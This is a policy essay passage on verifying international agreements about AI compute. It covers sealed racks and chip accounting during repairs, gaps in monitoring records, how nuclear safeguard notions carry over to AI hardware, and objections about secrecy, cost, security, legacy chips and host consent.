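### Opening a sealed rack for repair

A hypothetical data centre has 10,240 chips in 320 racks of 32, and 100 spares in a locked store. Inspectors confirm every chip's identity, put electronic seals on the racks and the store, and install cameras in the aisles and at the exits.

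Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which physically replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, the hypothetical data centre would replace 46 chips a year. Technicians also need access to fans, cables and power supplies. If they opened each rack six times a year, there would be 1,920 openings, more than five a day. Single-use metal seals would be impractical because every opening would require a new one.

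With electronic seals, a repair could proceed as follows:

1. The operator declares which rack it will open and which chip has failed.
2. A technician opens the rack, the seal logs the time, and a camera records the work.
3. The technician installs a spare and puts the failed chip in a sealed container.
4. After the rack closes, all 32 chips in it confirm their identities.
5. The verifier compares the declaration, seal log, images and identities.

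The accounts should balance exactly after every repair:

| Location | At the start | After one repair | After 46 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed in racks | 10,240 | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| Spares | 100 | 99 | 54 |
| Failed chips under seal | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| Total | 10,340 | 10,340 | 10,340 |

The failed chips are the weak point, because a dead chip cannot sign a statement. An operator could declare that a working chip had failed, sell it and put a dummy in the container. Inspectors should examine the failed chips in a laboratory before they go for recycling. Only 46 chips fail each year, so inspectors could examine all of them.

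How much this matters depends on how many chips would be enough for a violation. Nuclear inspectors use agreed significant quantities, but AI has no accepted equivalent. If the number were 1,000, an operator diverting that many in a year through false repairs would have to report a failure rate of almost 10 per cent, about 20 times the normal rate. But a state with 100 such data centres could obtain 4,600 chips a year by doubling the reported failure rate at each. Inspectors would therefore have to compare failure rates across the country as well as balance each site's accounts.

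While the rack is open for the repair, a technician could also add a connection or interfere with a monitoring device. Checking the chips' identities would not reveal either change, so inspectors would need photographs of the interior, seals on the monitoring devices, or occasional surprise visits to compare the wiring with its declared layout.

### A gap in the record

Now suppose that all the monitoring equipment in the data centre fails for six hours while the chips keep running. Inspectors can confirm afterwards that all 10,240 are present, but they have no record of what the chips computed. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the most they could have done is

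10,240 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 21,600 seconds ≈ 9 × 10²² operations

If the agreement limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations, the whole data centre would have to train for 282 days to reach the limit. A six-hour gap could conceal only about a thousandth of that, which is tolerable as long as inspectors add up the gaps. But six hours would be more than enough to retrain an existing model on a modest amount of new data. If the agreement prohibits such retraining, a single gap could conceal a complete violation.

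The 282-day length of the run also makes it less important that chips can change task in seconds. An operator could train in short bursts between periods of permitted work. If the bursts took up a fifth of the time, the run would last almost four years, and 14 checks at random moments would have a 96 per cent chance of hitting at least one burst. The checks would work only if the operator could not predict them and they could reliably recognise training. Faster chips or a lower limit on operations would shorten the time available for checks.

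### How the nuclear notions carry over

| Nuclear notion | Counterpart for AI hardware | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline inventory | A count at the factories and of declared stock | Well for new chips, poorly for those already sold |
| Identity | A secret key or manufacturing differences | Well for working chips, less well for dead ones |
| Containment | Sealed racks and rooms with monitored exits | Well for chips, but data must still get in and out |
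| Surveillance | Cameras, power sensors and network monitors | Well for moving hardware, uncertain for computation |
| Authentication | Signed measurements and workload records | Well, if both sides can trust the devices |
| Recovery after a gap | Recounting chips and recalculating saved work | Well for the count, not for unrecorded work |

Containment changes meaning the most when applied to AI hardware. A spent fuel cask can stay closed for decades, but a data centre that exchanged no data with the outside world would be of little use. Walls and seals can keep chips in place while a customer on another continent uses them over the internet. An export inspector could therefore find every chip in the authorised building and still not know who was using them. To address this, Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer.

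Inspectors recovering from a gap in monitoring would also have different priorities for AI chips than for nuclear material. A fresh inventory settles most of the important questions about stored uranium, but it may be almost irrelevant for AI chips if the violation was a training run. The operator could have copied the trained model elsewhere during the gap, and confiscating the chips would not bring it back. Inspectors would be unable to reconstruct what the chips had done, as happened with the history of Iran's centrifuge workshops, unless the operator had kept records they could check.

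*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the IAEA a vital role model and cites its discovery of discrepancies in North Korea's declaration. That example supports creating an independent inspectorate for AI hardware, but not copying the IAEA's methods, because a finished computation leaves nothing comparable to plutonium or waste for inspectors to sample.

The precedent is most useful for the narrower task of checking that declared chips stay in their data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras, mainly for this purpose. This is close to what the IAEA does with casks. It would establish where the hardware is, and inspectors could begin verifying how it is used as the other techniques mature.

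### Objections and replies

AI companies would worry about secrecy because their models are valuable and customers' data pass through the cables that a verifier would monitor. Hashes reduce the risk because they do not directly reveal the data, though a verifier could guess a very predictable message and check whether its hash matched. Adding unpredictable information, such as an exact timestamp, makes this harder. Baker noted that nearly all states had agreed to disclose the locations of their civilian nuclear facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union had even disclosed nuclear weapon bases. However, those disclosures did not give anyone a working weapon, whereas somebody who stole a model could use it at once. The companies therefore have good reason to demand that monitoring equipment be unable to send out raw data.

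The cost depends on what the verifier wants to know. Location checks look cheap compared with the value of the chips. Monitoring computation would require sensors, protected housings and separate computers for recalculation, and no full-scale system exists on which to base a cost estimate. Baker's rough calculation put the direct cost of inspections at no more than about what states accept for nuclear safeguards, but it assumes affordable verification hardware, which engineers have not finished developing.

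Monitoring equipment can also create security weaknesses. A flaw in a device attached to every chip could expose thousands of data centres, and a function that stops chips remotely would attract attackers. NVIDIA publishes the source code of the Fleet Intelligence agent and says that the agent can only read data and does not change the operator's configuration. Baker and colleagues recommend particular caution with mechanisms that can enforce rules as well as check them, such as requiring several parties to approve any action.

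Legislators disagree about how far to go. Foster's early plans, as he described them to Reuters, would have required regulators to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Huizenga's text leaves out the startup block, but Foster now plans a separate bill that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Since tracking can work without a shutdown function, there is a case for introducing tracking first and testing the shutdown function, which is more dangerous, separately.

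Chips already sold are a harder problem. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), designers must build security features into the silicon before sending a chip's design to the factory. A software update cannot add a missing circuit to a chip from 2023. Network monitors and power sensors can be fitted to older hardware, but only if the verifier knows where it is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that monitoring some data centres provides no information about activities in others.

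Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. A facility near that limit could hold about 10,000 chips, only 0.05 per cent of the world's stock. Old chips will eventually fail or become uneconomic, so a tracking system that begins with new production will cover a growing share of the stock. In the meantime, better algorithms may reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, so a hidden stock that is too small today could become large enough.

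Finally, every method that needs equipment in a data centre depends on the host's consent. A state can expel inspectors, as North Korea did, or refuse them access to the most important sites, as Iran has. Baker and colleagues reply that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation, so that other states could react without proof of what the chips had computed. Export controls can also help secure consent, because a seller can make monitoring a condition of delivery. They are less effective once the buyer has the chips or can obtain them elsewhere, and they do not subject the seller to monitoring. The American proposals would monitor chips abroad but exempt those at home, whereas a treaty between rivals would probably have to admit foreign inspectors to American data centres too.
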